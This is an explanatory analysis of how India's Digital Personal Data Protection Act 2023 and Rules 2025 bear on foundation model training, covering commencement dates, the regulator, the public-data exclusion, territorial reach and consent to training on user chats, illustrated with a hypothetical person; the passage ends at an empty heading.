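# India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act and foundation models: training, retention and unlearning

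## How India's data protection law works and when it takes effect

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the Act) is India's general law on digital personal data. The Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025 (the Rules), made under it, supply details such as what a notice must contain and how long a company keeps its records. Once the main duties start, anyone who uses another person's data will need that person's consent or one of a short list of other grounds, and will have to erase the data when the purpose has ended, subject to exceptions. The closest foreign equivalent is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

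The Act does not mention artificial intelligence, and its examples involve banks, online shops, a pharmacy and an estate broker. It still matters to companies that build foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses) because they gather enormous amounts of text, much of it about people. There are no reports of an Indian court or regulator applying the Act to model training, so any account of what it requires of developers is an interpretation of its wording.

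In August 2017 the Supreme Court held, in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v Union of India*, that the Constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. A government committee drafted a data protection bill in 2018. The government brought a revised version to Parliament in 2019 but withdrew it in August 2022. A shorter bill received the President's assent on 11 August 2023. The Rules came in November 2025, after close to eight years of deliberation, according to *Dawn of India's new privacy era*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

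### The Act's vocabulary

Section 2 of *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), as published on India Code, the government's statute database, defines **personal data** as data about an individual "identifiable by or in relation to such data". The definition has no separate class of sensitive data, and it does not require the data to be secret or true. A record without a name can qualify if something else in it, or its context, identifies one person. "Data" means "a representation of information, facts, concepts, opinions or instructions" in a form that suits people or machines, so a stranger's opinion of someone is data about that person. The Act covers only digital data, including digitised paper records.

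The **data principal** is the person the data is about ("data subject" in the GDPR). For a child, meaning anyone under eighteen, the term also includes her parents or guardian. The Act uses "she" for people of every gender.

A **data fiduciary** (the GDPR says "controller") is whoever, alone or with others, "determines the purpose and means of processing" personal data. It can be a company, a government department or an individual. A **data processor**, such as a cloud host or payroll contractor, handles personal data on a fiduciary's behalf. Under section 8(1), the fiduciary is responsible for what its processor does, regardless of the contract between them.

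**Processing** means a wholly or partly automated operation, or a set of them, on digital personal data. The Act's examples include collection, storage, retrieval, use, sharing, and erasure or destruction, so a company that only stores such data is processing it.

The **specified purpose** is the purpose the fiduciary stated in its notice to the data principal, and much of the law on erasure depends on it. A **consent manager** is a company registered with the regulator that lets a person give, review and withdraw her consents to many fiduciaries from one place.

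Section 3 extends the Act to processing outside India if it is "in connection with any activity related to offering of goods or services" to people in India. This covers a California developer that sells a chatbot to users in India when it processes their conversations. It is less certain that the Act also covers training the model, but "in connection with" is broad enough to support that reading, since the developer could not offer the chatbot without training the model.

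### Three starting dates

The Act received assent in 2023, but section 1(2) leaves it to the central government to decide when it takes effect, with different dates allowed for different provisions. The government set three dates in a notification, *G.S.R. 843(E)* (2025), which the compliance firm MYND Integrated Solutions reproduces. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) follow the same schedule.

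| Date | What starts | Sections of the Act | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, creation and staffing of the regulator, rule-making powers, amendments to the telecom tribunal and right-to-information laws | 2, 18–26, 35, 38–43, 44(1), 44(3) | 1, 2, 17–21 |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, and the power to act against those that breach their conditions | 6(9), 27(1)(d) | 4 |
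| 13 May 2027 | Scope, consent and notice, duties of fiduciaries, rights of data principals, exemptions, most of the regulator's powers, penalties, repeal of the older law | 3–5, the rest of 6, 7–17, the rest of 27, 28–34, 36, 37, 44(2) | 3, 5–16, 22, 23 |

The Act's definitions are already in force, but section 3, which sets out what the Act applies to, is not. A developer that trains a model in December 2026 has no duty under the Act to obtain consent or erase data. The Act may still apply to older data, however. If the developer still holds its training text on 13 May 2027, it will be storing personal data on that day, and storage counts as processing.

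Sources differ by one day on when the Act's provisions take effect. The notification is dated 13 November 2025 but sets the start dates by counting from its publication in the official gazette. *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules*, by the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, puts publication on 14 November and the main start on 14 May 2027. *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified*, from the government's Press Information Bureau (2025), also dates the Rules to 14 November. The ministry has since given the main start as 13 May 2027, in a statement reported by the news agency IANS in *Personal data protection* (2026). India Code's commencement footnote also counts from 13 November, but it lists sections 36 and 37 under both the first and last start dates, while the notification puts them in May 2027.

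Nothing published since has changed the timetable. In February, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (2026) issued a corrigendum that corrects wording and punctuation in the Rules. The government issued the Removal of Difficulties Order of 2026 under section 43, which allows it to resolve problems in the Act by order. The order deals with consent for children and for people with disabilities, and with data audits, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026). The ministry repeated the May date more than five weeks after that article appeared on 7 October.

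The Supreme Court could still change when the law takes effect. *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked* (Anandan, 2026) reports that the court is considering a constitutional challenge to the breadth of the exemptions for state bodies. Those exemptions have little to do with private model developers, but a ruling might go beyond the petitions.

Until May 2027, the older law applies. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates identifies it as section 43A of the Information Technology Act, 2000, and the 2011 rules made under it. Section 43A requires a company to pay compensation if it negligently fails to keep sensitive personal data reasonably secure and this causes someone a wrongful loss. The 2011 rules limit "sensitive" data to categories such as passwords, financial details, health and biometrics, and exclude anything freely available in the public domain. The older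 law can therefore apply to a developer that stores users' conversations about their illnesses and lets them leak, but it hardly affects one that copies public web pages. Section 44(2) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act deletes section 43A on the day the new duties begin.

### A regulator without members

The Data Protection Board of India (the Board) is to hear complaints and impose penalties. It has formally existed since November 2025, with a head office in the National Capital Region around Delhi, according to MYND Integrated Solutions' (2026) summary of the founding notification. Another notification, *G.S.R. 845(E)* (MYND Integrated Solutions, 2025), set its size at four members.

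Nobody had filled those seats a year later. In a circular of 6 May 2026, *Appointment to the post of Chairperson and other Members*, the ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members. That makes five posts, but the notification provides for only four, because the Act counts the chairperson as a member. On 16 November, the Hindustan Times (2026) reported in *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* that the appointments were not final as of 14 November, citing an unnamed ministry official.

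The vacancy already has practical consequences. Since 13 November, companies with a net worth of at least two crore (20 million) rupees have been able to apply to become consent managers, and the ministry has launched a portal for applications. IANS reports that the Board will assess them. Verma (2026) asks in *DPDP Dilemma* whether the Board is ready to receive them.

Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, noted in August that a growing number of court decisions refer people to a Board that is "absent in fact". Section 39, in force since November 2025, bars civil courts from hearing any matter "for which the Board is empowered". For now this excludes few cases, at least on a literal reading, because the Board's power to take up a data principal's complaint does not start until May 2027. If the Board still has no members then, a data principal could find the civil courts closed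 and the Board unable to act, leaving her little recourse besides a petition to a High Court.

No official body can yet explain to model developers how the Act applies to them, and members of the Data Protection Board will serve terms of only two years once they take office.

### How developers build and run a foundation model

The Act's terms attach to particular operations on particular data, so the steps matter. For a language model there are roughly four.

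Programs called crawlers collect text by copying web pages in bulk. The developer adds other material, such as books, computer code and licensed news archives, then removes duplicates, spam and sometimes strings that look like phone numbers or e-mail addresses. Because these filters look for patterns, they miss personal information in ordinary prose, such as a sentence that names a woman and describes her divorce. The resulting training corpus can run to trillions of words. It is ordinary stored data, and a developer can search it, copy it and delete lines from it.

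**Pretraining.** Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to a network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. At each position the network computes a probability for every possible next token. Training lowers the average penalty for giving the real next token a low probability:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

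Here θ stands for all the weights, x_t for the token at position t, and N for the number of tokens. After each small batch of text, the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces L, and it repeats this many times. If the corpus contains "the capital of Karnataka is Bengaluru", the shift makes "Bengaluru" a little more probable after the first five words, and the same arithmetic applies to a sentence about a private person.

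When training ends, the developer keeps the model's weights. No row or file in the weights belongs to a particular person, and each training document has slightly changed all of them. Models can still sometimes reproduce specific training text or facts about a person, which researchers call memorisation.

A pretrained model continues text. To turn it into an assistant, the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on much smaller collections of example answers written by contractors, ratings of which of two answers is better, and tasks with checkable results. Some developers also use their customers' conversations. Fine-tuning changes the same weights as pretraining, in the same kind of small steps, and is the usual way that text a user typed in private influences a model other people use.

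When a user sends a message, the network computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The software often gives the network other text too, such as the user's earlier chats, a document she uploaded or web search results. An output filter, which is separate from the model's weights, may block some answers before they reach her. The service also logs the exchange, typically with an account name and a time, for billing, troubleshooting and detecting abuse. If the developer later selects some of these logs for fine-tuning, they also become part of a training corpus, and copies of the same conversation are then stored in two places under two retention schedules.

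A developer may hold personal data in its training corpus, its weights and its logs. The corpus and logs are clearly digital text about people, but whether weights are personal data is disputed.

Under the Act, whoever determines the purpose and means of processing personal data is a data fiduciary. A developer that chooses what to collect and what to train on does this, so it is a data fiduciary for any personal data in the corpus to which the Act applies. A company that rents computers to the developer, or a contractor whose staff rate the model's answers, appears to be a data processor.

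When a bank uses a developer's model to run its help desk, the bank decides why its customers' questions are processed, and the developer, answering them on the bank's instructions, is the bank's processor. If the developer keeps those questions to improve its next model, it is processing them for its own purpose, and on the wording of section 2 it becomes a fiduciary for that use. Publishing the model's weights adds more parties, because everyone who runs a copy decides what to do with it, and the developer has no access to those copies.

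### The five example records

These concepts are easier to test on a hypothetical person. Meera is an adult who lives in Pune, writes a blog and sits on the board of a small company. The developer of an AI assistant ends up with five records about her.

| Record | How it came to exist | Where the developer first holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Her public blog post | She wrote it and published it under her own name | Training corpus |
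| A newspaper article naming her | A reporter wrote it and the paper put it online | Training corpus |
| Her entry as a company director | It stands in a statutory register that the public can consult | Training corpus |
| Her home address | A stranger posted it on a forum without asking her | Training corpus |
| Her chats with the AI assistant | She typed them into the developer's own service | Logs, and the corpus as well if the developer fine-tunes on them |

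The first four are equally easy for a crawler to copy, and they look alike in the corpus. They differ in who made the data public and whether that person had a legal duty to do so, but the crawler does not normally record either fact.

The chats are the only record that came to the developer from Meera herself, and the only one for which it could easily have shown her a notice, since it has an account and an address for her. With the other four records, it may not know that she exists.

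The records can overlap. Her blog might mention the company, and the newspaper might print the street where she lives, so deleting one record could leave the same fact in another. The example also assumes that the developer copied the first four records in 2026, trained a model on them that year, and still holds both the corpus and the weights on 13 May 2027.

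## When public web data falls outside the Act

Developers copy most of their training text from public web pages without asking the people it mentions. Section 3(c)(ii) of the Act, the public-data exclusion, places some of that text outside the law. If personal data meets the section's test, none of the Act's duties to the data principal apply, including those on notice, consent, security safeguards and erasure. Otherwise, the Act applies, and the developer needs consent or another legal ground to use the data.

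Few data protection laws have such a clear-cut exclusion for public data. Singapore lets organisations use public data without consent but keeps their other duties in place, and China allows its use only within a reasonable scope, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI in India*. The GDPR has no exclusion for public data.

### What the words cover

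Section 3(c)(ii), as published on India Code, excludes personal data "made or caused to be made publicly available" by the data principal herself or by someone who has "an obligation under any law for the time being in force in India" to publish it. In the Act's one illustration, an individual who blogs her views has made her personal data public on social media, and the Act does not apply.

The exclusion applies to the data and sets no condition on how anyone later uses it. The preceding exclusion, section 3(c)(i), does depend on the user's purpose, since it covers data that an individual processes "for any personal or domestic purpose".

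"Made" plainly covers data a person posts herself. "Caused to be made" also covers someone who gives a newspaper a statement about herself for publication or asks a conference to list her as a speaker. It is unclear how much further the phrase extends. A politician whose conduct attracts coverage has loosely caused that coverage, but if that were enough, almost nobody in the news would have any protection. That reading would also make the part about legal obligations nearly redundant, since a company director could be said to cause her own entry in the register by taking the job.

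Neither the Act nor the Rules defines "publicly available". A page that anyone can open without an account qualifies on any reading, but it is less clear whether a post qualifies if only logged-in members of a very large platform can see it.

The data must also relate to the person who published it. If Meera writes on her blog that her brother has diabetes, the Act does not cover the sentence as her personal data, but it does cover it as his, because he did not publish it. A child's parents also count as the data principal, so a father's public post about his daughter arguably counts as hers, and a developer could then use it without the parental consent that the Act normally requires.

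This ground applies only if Indian law requires the data to be published, not if it merely permits publication. India Briefing gives the examples of corporate filings, court records and regulatory disclosures that the law requires to be published. If Meera were also a director of a British company, her entry in the British register would not qualify on this ground.

How much data this part of the exclusion covers depends on other statutes, and the Act has already changed one of them. Section 44(3) amended the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens demand records from public bodies. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, relied on section 3 to defend the amendment. The Wire quotes an activist, Nayak, who replied that the amendment exempts all personal information from disclosure by default and that section 3 "does little to rescue RTI from curtailment". If Nayak is right, public bodies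 will no longer have to publish as much about named people, and the exclusion will cover less of what they do publish.

### The argument that scraped text is outside the Act

Several lawyers have read the exclusion as a general permission to train on web data. Kazia and Kittane (2026), in *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework*, wrote that datasets scraped from public web pages or public social media profiles for AI training "will be beyond the purview" of the Act, which they thought might give developers in India a competitive edge. *Privacy and data protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a note from JSA, another Indian law firm, says the exclusion allows "unrestricted use" for training. A practice guide from Chambers and Partners says more cautiously that such training "may not fall foul" of the Act.

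Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The data principal, or someone with a legal duty to do so, made the personal data in the scraped text public.
2. The exclusion belongs to the data, so it holds for every later use, including training.
3. The exclusion lasts even if the page disappears or its owner restricts who can see it.
4. The Act therefore does not govern the collection or storage of the text, or training on it.

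The Act's wording gives good support to the claim about new uses. The claim that the exclusion lasts is more doubtful, but defensible. The claim about who published the data is false for a large class of web text, so the conclusion fails for that text.

### Who published the data

Kazia and Kittane state the condition correctly, then write as if every public web page met it. Other people published much of what is online about a private person, such as a match report, a customer's complaint about her shop or an old classmate's photograph. The Future of Privacy Forum says the Act still covers data others have shared on blogs, social media or public directories. Policy experts quoted by Storyboard18 in December 2025 made the same point about AI training data, much of which third parties had made public. JSA's note also includes the condition, a sentence after the phrase about unrestricted use.

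A training corpus will hold both data that people published about themselves and other personal data. In *Publicly Available Data under the DPDP Act*, a 2026 article in the Law School Policy Review, Darugar and Rajkotwala accept that the Act places no limits on processing that uses only the first kind. Once other personal data enters the pipeline, they argue, the Act applies to that data even if the rest was public. This seems right. A forum post containing someone else's personal data does not bring the whole corpus under the Act, but the post itself stays covered no matter how many self-published blogs the corpus also contains.

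Suppose another site copies Meera's blog post word for word, and the crawler finds only the copy. Whoever copied it is not Meera and had no legal duty to publish it. The text of section 3 still favours the developer, because Meera did make that data public and nothing requires the developer to take it from her own page. The Act defines data as a "representation" of information, and a verbatim copy appears to be the same representation.

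If a stranger paraphrases a woman's blog post, the exclusion for personal data that people make public themselves would not cover the paraphrase, even if every fact came from her blog, because the stranger wrote and published it. This distinction is awkward in practice, and a regulator might prefer to ask whether she had already made the facts public, which would put the paraphrase outside the Act too. Under either approach, the exclusion does not cover a screenshot of something she posted to a closed group, because she never made it public.

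Many platforms show a new user's posts to everyone until she changes a setting. On a broad reading of section 3, a user who never opened the settings page has still made her posts public. Section 6 requires consent to involve a "clear affirmative action", but section 3 has no such words, so Parliament may have meant to set a lower bar. But a setting she never noticed could not count as consent to even one use of her data, and on this reading it would remove every protection the Act gives her posts, for all uses by anyone.

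Darugar and Rajkotwala want the Board to ask whether the data became public through the person's "meaningful choice" rather than through a platform default or mere technical visibility. The Board could adopt that view without rewriting the statute, since "made or caused to be made" needs interpreting anyway. The developer's case is much weaker where a platform changes old private posts to public by itself, because the user did not make them public.

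### Old posts, new uses

Meera wrote her post for a few dozen readers, and a developer used it to train a model that millions of people consult. Many privacy laws would treat that change of context as important, but section 3(c)(ii) has no condition about scale, purpose or later use. Darugar and Rajkotwala concede this, although they dislike the result. India Briefing's September 2026 guidance on public data likewise finds nothing in the Act that expressly ends the exclusion when a company combines excluded data with other data or uses it for AI. The argument for exclusion therefore holds for the text of the post itself.

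The exclusion does not cover new data that a company derives from the post. If a system reads five years of Meera's writing and concludes that she is depressed, that conclusion is personal data she never published. According to JSA's note, inferences about a person may be new personal data, for which the fiduciary needs a separate legal ground. India Briefing lists inference among the activities that do not automatically end the exclusion. This is consistent with JSA's view if the posts stay outside the Act while the inference falls within it. The issue affects a running assistant more than pretraining, because the assistant can write statements about Meera that appear nowhere in her posts.

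The Constitution might supply a limit that the statute lacks. Darugar and Rajkotwala read the Supreme Court's judgment in *Puttaswamy* as affirming that information does not lose all privacy protection merely because the public can see it. They use the judgment to argue for a narrow interpretation of the exclusion, but do not claim that it allows the Board to ignore clear words. Unless a court strikes the provision down or reads it down, the Board must apply it as enacted. They add that any limit on training that uses only excluded data would have to come from Parliament.

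State agencies also scrape public pages. The Federal's *Web scraping of public data does not violate privacy, says Home Ministry* reports that the ministry told a parliamentary committee its agencies' scraping does not breach privacy because they do not collect personal data. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of personal data, which includes public facts. The Act would not need an exclusion for public posts if they were not personal data.

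### When she deletes the post

Suppose a crawler copies Meera's public post in 2026, and in June 2027 she deletes it or restricts it to friends. The developer still has its copy. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether the Act applies to data that was public when collected but no longer is, and leaves the question open.

Data that "is made" publicly available could mean data that someone has published at some time, or data that is public now. The illustration supports the first reading, because X "has publicly made available" her data and nothing suggests that her later conduct matters. The first reading is also more practical. If the exclusion ended when the data was taken down, the developer would have no way of knowing when its duties began, and it would immediately be storing personal data without a ground.

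On the other hand, the Act's long title recognises people's right to protect their personal data as well as the need to process it. When data falls outside the Act, Meera cannot require the developer to erase it, so deleting the original is almost the only step she can take. A reading that gives her deletion no effect leaves her with very little recourse. Darugar and Rajkotwala ask for guidance that would prevent "temporary or unintended exposure" from causing a permanent loss of protection.

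As the Act is now worded, the reading that favours developers is somewhat stronger. It is weakest where data was exposed by accident, such as a private album that Meera left open for an hour, because there is then doubt about whether she "made" the data public at all, as well as about duration.

### Meera's first four records

| Record | Who made it public | Likely position under section 3(c)(ii) | What could change it |
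|---|---|---|---|
| Her blog post | Meera | Outside the Act | Passages about other people are inside it |
| The newspaper article | The newspaper, without a legal duty | Inside the Act | Anything she gave the reporter for publication may be outside |
| Her entry as a company director | The keeper of the register | Outside the Act, if company law requires publication | The developer may hold a rewritten version from a commercial directory |
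| Her home address | A stranger | Inside the Act | She may have published the address herself elsewhere |

The Act has no exemption for journalism, which may surprise people who assume that newspaper articles are free to use. Arun Prabhu, a partner at the law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas, said in Business Standard's *DPDP Act lacks clear safeguards for investigative journalism* (2026) that the grounds for processing without consent do not clearly cover everything investigative reporting needs. He called the approach "a deliberate drafting choice". The government maintains that the Act does not impinge on press freedom.

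The Digital News Publishers Association, which represents 21 news organisations, has challenged the Act in the Supreme Court. Its counsel argued that the missing exemption amounts to pre-censorship (Roy and Chatterjee, 2026, *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*). The court asked the government to respond and listed the case for 17 November alongside the pending petitions (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law*). There are no reports of a ruling.

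A win for the publishers might do little for model developers. Prabhu suggests a new ground or exemption for journalistic purposes, linked to recognised standards such as the Press Council's norms. Training a language model is not reporting, so such an exemption would probably protect the newspaper but not the developer's copy. A licence from the newspaper does not solve the problem either, because the Act is concerned with Meera's permission, not the publisher's.

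### Checking who published what

A developer that wants to rely on the exclusion needs to know who made each record public. The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), an industry body with more than 600 members, told the electronics and IT ministry (MeitY) in August 2025 that this was not practically feasible (Nagar, 2025, *IAMAI raises concerns over DPDP Act clause impacting AI model training*). IAMAI was particularly worried about data that someone publishes under a legal duty and others re-share long afterwards, so that a developer finds it far from the original register. It warned that startups and smaller companies would suffer most, and said that the United States and China had kept the burden on their own AI companies light.

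IAMAI asked for an amendment removing barriers to training or fine-tuning on publicly available personal data. Until Parliament could act, it wanted the government to use its power under section 17(5) to exempt developers, provided that they used only publicly available data and processed it solely for training or fine-tuning.

The submission recorded that two members, the telecom operator Reliance Jio and Culver Max Entertainment, which runs Sony's television channels in India, had "divergent views". Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training* also reports the dissent, but neither account explains what the two companies wanted instead.

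Meta had raised the same difficulty four months earlier. *Meta Hopes India's DPDP Act and Copyright Provisions Can Attract AI* (Pandey, 2025) reports that Sunil Abraham, a public policy director at the company, suggested that Parliament may have meant the exclusion to permit model training, but said that companies would struggle to verify who had published the data. He proposed a "small modification" that would let a fiduciary test whether the data had been made "legally available". The change would be larger than that phrase suggests, because it would replace the question of who published the data with whether publication was lawful. Most newspaper articles about Meera would then pass.

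These requests weaken the broad reading of the existing law. If section 3(c)(ii) already covered everything on the open web, IAMAI would have had no reason to seek an amendment. The industry body's view of what the text now covers is closer to that of Darugar and Rajkotwala than to that of the lawyers who call scraped datasets exempt, but it disagrees with Darugar and Rajkotwala about what the law should be.

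IAMAI is also largely right on the facts. A crawler can record a page's address and the time of copying, but neither identifies the person who uploaded the text. A developer can sort data by source, since an official register or a court's website is easy to recognise and a personal blog usually belongs to the person named on it. This does not work for social media and forums, where people post data about themselves and about others in the same thread, often in the same sentence. India Briefing advises companies to record their sources, the kinds of personal data in each, and the contract terms for any dataset they bought. Such records would help a developer argue that the Act does not cover data from the register, and perhaps the blog, but they would not help with the forum.

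The Act does not state who must prove that the exclusion applies. Where a fiduciary relies on consent, section 6(10) requires it to prove that it gave notice and obtained consent, and the Board may well expect similar proof from a developer that claims to be outside the Act. Difficulty of proof is a poor defence because section 3(c)(ii) has no exception for cases that a developer cannot check, though the difficulty is a good reason to change the law.

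IAPP has published an argument for a compromise, which accepts that a literal consent requirement for every item of public data is unworkable but objects equally to unrestricted use of that data. The Act as written contains no such compromise, so adopting one would need new legislation or conditions attached to an exemption.

There are no reports of a direct government reply to IAMAI, and ministers and officials have made inconsistent statements elsewhere. In MeitY's *Web Scraping for Training AI Models* (2025), a written answer to Parliament six months before IAMAI's submission, the junior minister Jitin Prasada said that organisations scraping publicly available user data must comply with the Act, including by obtaining consent. The answer did not mention section 3(c)(ii). Read literally, it contradicts the Act's illustration about the blogger. It makes more sense as a statement about data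 that the section does not exclude, though Prasada did not say so.

In December 2025 Vaishnaw told the lower house that anybody using a citizen's personal data would need consent, according to The Tribune. But the government's AI governance guidelines, published a month earlier, list "exemptions for training models on publicly available data" among the issues that putting the Act into effect should resolve, according to a summary from JSA (2025). The Rules, issued the same month as the guidelines, do not define "made publicly available" or mention scraping, as Darugar and Rajkotwala observe. A minister's answer cannot amend a statute, so the Board and the courts will have to start from the words of section 3.

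Other laws still apply to data outside the Act. Prasada's answer cites section 43 of the Information Technology Act, which deals with unauthorised access to computers. JSA warns in its note that scraping can breach copyright or a website's contract terms.

### Training outside India

Many foundation models are trained abroad, so even data not covered by the public-data exclusion may fall outside the Act. Section 3(a) covers processing within India, whoever the customers are. Section 3(b) covers processing elsewhere only if it is connected with "any activity related to offering of goods or services" in India.

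That wording is broad enough to cover a California developer's training as well as its Indian users' chats. JSA's note also lists training, along with development and deployment, as processing by foreign companies that the Act can cover when it is connected with an offer in India.

The first of two serious objections concerns timing. A developer may train a model with no plans for India and start selling there a year later. The training was not connected with any Indian offer when it took place, and it is doubtful that a later offer could make it unlawful. The later offer might still bring the developer's processing from then on under the Act, including storage of the corpus if it keeps the text to improve the product.

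The other objection is that section 3(b) requires an offer to people in India but does not require the processed data to be about them. If a French blogger wrote about a neighbour, a literal reading would give that neighbour rights under Indian law because the developer also has customers in Mumbai. A court might avoid this by limiting section 3(b) to data about people in India. It might instead require a closer connection between the processing and the offer, which could exclude general pretraining altogether while still covering users' chats. The text does not settle which approach is correct, but Meera's address would stay within the Act only under the first.

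The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a developer that offers nothing in India can scrape even data that falls outside the public-data exclusion, such as a stranger's post about Meera, without any duty under the Act. The GDPR, by contrast, also covers foreign companies that monitor people's behaviour within the European Union. India's withdrawn 2019 bill had a comparable provision on profiling people in India, but the 2023 Act has none.

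Indirect sales are harder to classify. A foreign developer might sell access to its model only to an Indian bank, whose customers then use it through the bank's help desk. The developer itself makes no offer to those customers, but the words "any activity related to" an offer are probably wide enough to cover supplying the model behind the bank's service. It is less clear that the Act covers publishing weights for anyone to download, because a free worldwide download may not be an offer to people in India.

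Because the Act's coverage depends on where processing happens, it treats similar companies differently. Section 3(a) covers a startup that trains in Bengaluru and sells only to customers abroad. If the same startup rented computers in Singapore, kept the text there and sold to the same customers, neither part of section 3 would obviously apply to the training. Abraham hoped that the public-data exclusion would attract data centres to India, but for data that doesn't qualify for the exclusion, the territorial rule gives a company serving only foreign customers a reason to train elsewhere.

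Enforcement abroad will be difficult under any reading of section 3(b). According to Chambers and Partners' guide, the authorities would struggle to act against foreign companies with no tangible presence in India. A developer with an Indian subsidiary, staff or paying customers has more to lose from a penalty, and the broad reading of section 3(b) would also cover its training.

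## Consent to training, and the exemptions that remove the need for it

Three of Meera's records are probably subject to the Act: the newspaper article, the home address that a stranger posted, and her chats with the AI assistant. If the developer still holds them on 13 May 2027, it will need a legal ground for each one, or an exemption.

Section 4 allows personal data to be processed only if the data principal has consented or the processing is one of the "certain legitimate uses" in section 7. The purpose must also be lawful, but section 4(2) defines a lawful purpose as any that the law does not expressly forbid, so training a language model easily qualifies.

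The Act's "certain legitimate uses" differ from the GDPR's "legitimate interests," which let a company process data without consent when its interests outweigh the person's. The Act has no such balancing test. It also lacks the GDPR's contract ground, which covers processing that a company needs to perform its contract with a customer. The Future of Privacy Forum notes both omissions and calls the result a consent-centric regime.

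### The closed list in section 7

| Clause | What it permits | Use to a private developer that wants to train |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The purpose for which a person voluntarily gave her data, unless she objects | Arguable for chats |
| (b), (c) | State benefits and services, and the State's functions under law | None, though a public agency might rely on (c) for its own model |
| (d), (e) | Disclosures to the State that a law requires, and compliance with court orders | None |
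| (f), (g), (h) | Medical emergencies, epidemics and disasters | None for general training |
| (i) | Employment, and protecting an employer from loss | At most, an internal model trained on staff data |

Singh (2026), in *The consent that was not*, argues that these uses are together broad enough to leave little of the consent rule. That is a fair concern about employers and the State, but the uses give a company that scrapes the web almost no exemption from consent.

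No clause covers the newspaper article or the home address. Consent is also impractical, because a developer with no relationship to the people in scraped text cannot realistically identify and contact them, as the Future of Privacy Forum observes. On a strict reading, a developer subject to the Act cannot lawfully keep or train on what strangers wrote about private individuals after May 2027, unless an exemption applies. This is why the industry has asked for amendments to the Act.

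### Consent to training on chats

The developer can at least ask Meera for consent to train on her chats. Section 6(1), as published on India Code, requires her consent to be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous with a clear affirmative action". Her consent must also signify agreement to the specified purpose, and it covers only the personal data necessary for that purpose.

**Clear affirmative action.** Meera has to do something that shows agreement. A training switch that was already on when she opened her account fails this test, since leaving it on doesn't show that she agreed. An e-mail announcing new terms and treating continued use as acceptance is little better, because typing her next question shows that she wants an answer, not that she accepts the terms.

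Consent must be **specific**. "To improve our services" could mean fixing a software fault or training a model that millions of strangers will use. Rule 3 of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules requires the notice to state the purpose and to describe specifically the goods, services or uses that the processing will enable. This is awkward for developers of foundation models, who do not know how their models will later be used. A notice could accurately state that the company will train general-purpose language models on a user's conversations and offer them to other people and businesses, but it is uncertain whether the Data Protection Board would accept that as specific. *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy*, from iSPIRT, a technology think tank that works with the government, warns that consent risks becoming a formality where the purposes of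 AI training are not clearly defined.

**Informed.** Rule 3 also governs the form of the notice. A user must be able to understand it independently of any other information, so a sentence deep in the terms of service will not do, and neither will a bare link to a privacy policy. The notice must be in plain language and contain:

- an itemised description of the personal data;
- the purpose or purposes, with the description of uses;
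- a link through which she can withdraw consent as easily as she gave it, exercise her other rights and complain to the Board.

Section 5(3) entitles her to read it in English or any language in the Eighth Schedule to the Constitution, which lists 22.

A bank can itemise the fields on a form, but a chatbot developer cannot know in advance what users will enter. Meera might describe an illness or paste in a payslip. The developer could list the kinds of material it takes (typed messages, uploaded files, voice recordings, ratings of answers), which is probably the most the rule can sensibly require.

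Consent is limited to the personal data necessary for the stated purpose. The Act gives the example of a telemedicine app that asks a user for consent to process her data for its service and to read her phone's contact list. She agrees to both, but her consent covers only the service, because the service does not need her contact list.

Suppose the developer's notice gives one purpose, running the assistant. Training on Meera's chats is not necessary for that, because the network answers her with the weights it already has and would answer just as well if the developer deleted the conversation a minute later. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently can supply an assistant without training on the customer's conversations. iSPIRT reports that OpenAI does not train on business and API customers' data by default and that Anthropic makes a similar commitment for its commercial products. These terms weaken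 the argument that training is necessary because the assistant would get worse over time without fresh conversations to learn from.

The developer can avoid the problem by naming training as a separate purpose, which Rule 3 allows by referring to "purpose or purposes". Section 6(1) then requires only that the data be necessary for training, and conversations easily meet that test when the developer is fine-tuning on them. Consent to training would still not cover the user's name, account number or phone number, because training does not need them.

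**Free and unconditional.** The Act requires consent to be "free" and "unconditional" but defines neither word, which leaves open whether a developer can refuse to serve people who decline training. "Unconditional" could mean that users must consent without reservations, which would leave the company free to set its terms of business. It could also mean that the company may not make something else, such as access to the service, depend on their consent. The second meaning is more convincing, because every other word in the Act's list of consent requirements protects the person consenting, and a rule against users' reservations would protect only the company.

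Developers could cite section 6(5) to justify withholding a service from users who withdraw consent to training. The section makes the data principal bear the consequences of withdrawing consent, and its illustration allows an online shop to stop taking orders from a customer who has withdrawn. But a shop needs the customer's details to deliver an order, so the illustration does not establish that a company may withhold a service it could supply without the data. A free version that trains on chats, offered beside a paid version that does not, is harder to judge. Much would depend on whether the price left users a real choice.

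If a developer bundles the two anyway, section 6(2) invalidates only the infringing part of the consent, so Meera's agreement to use the assistant would remain valid but her agreement to training would not. The developer could face a penalty of up to ₹50 crore (500 million rupees), the maximum the Press Information Bureau gives for ordinary breaches by a data fiduciary.

### Consumer terms and other people's data

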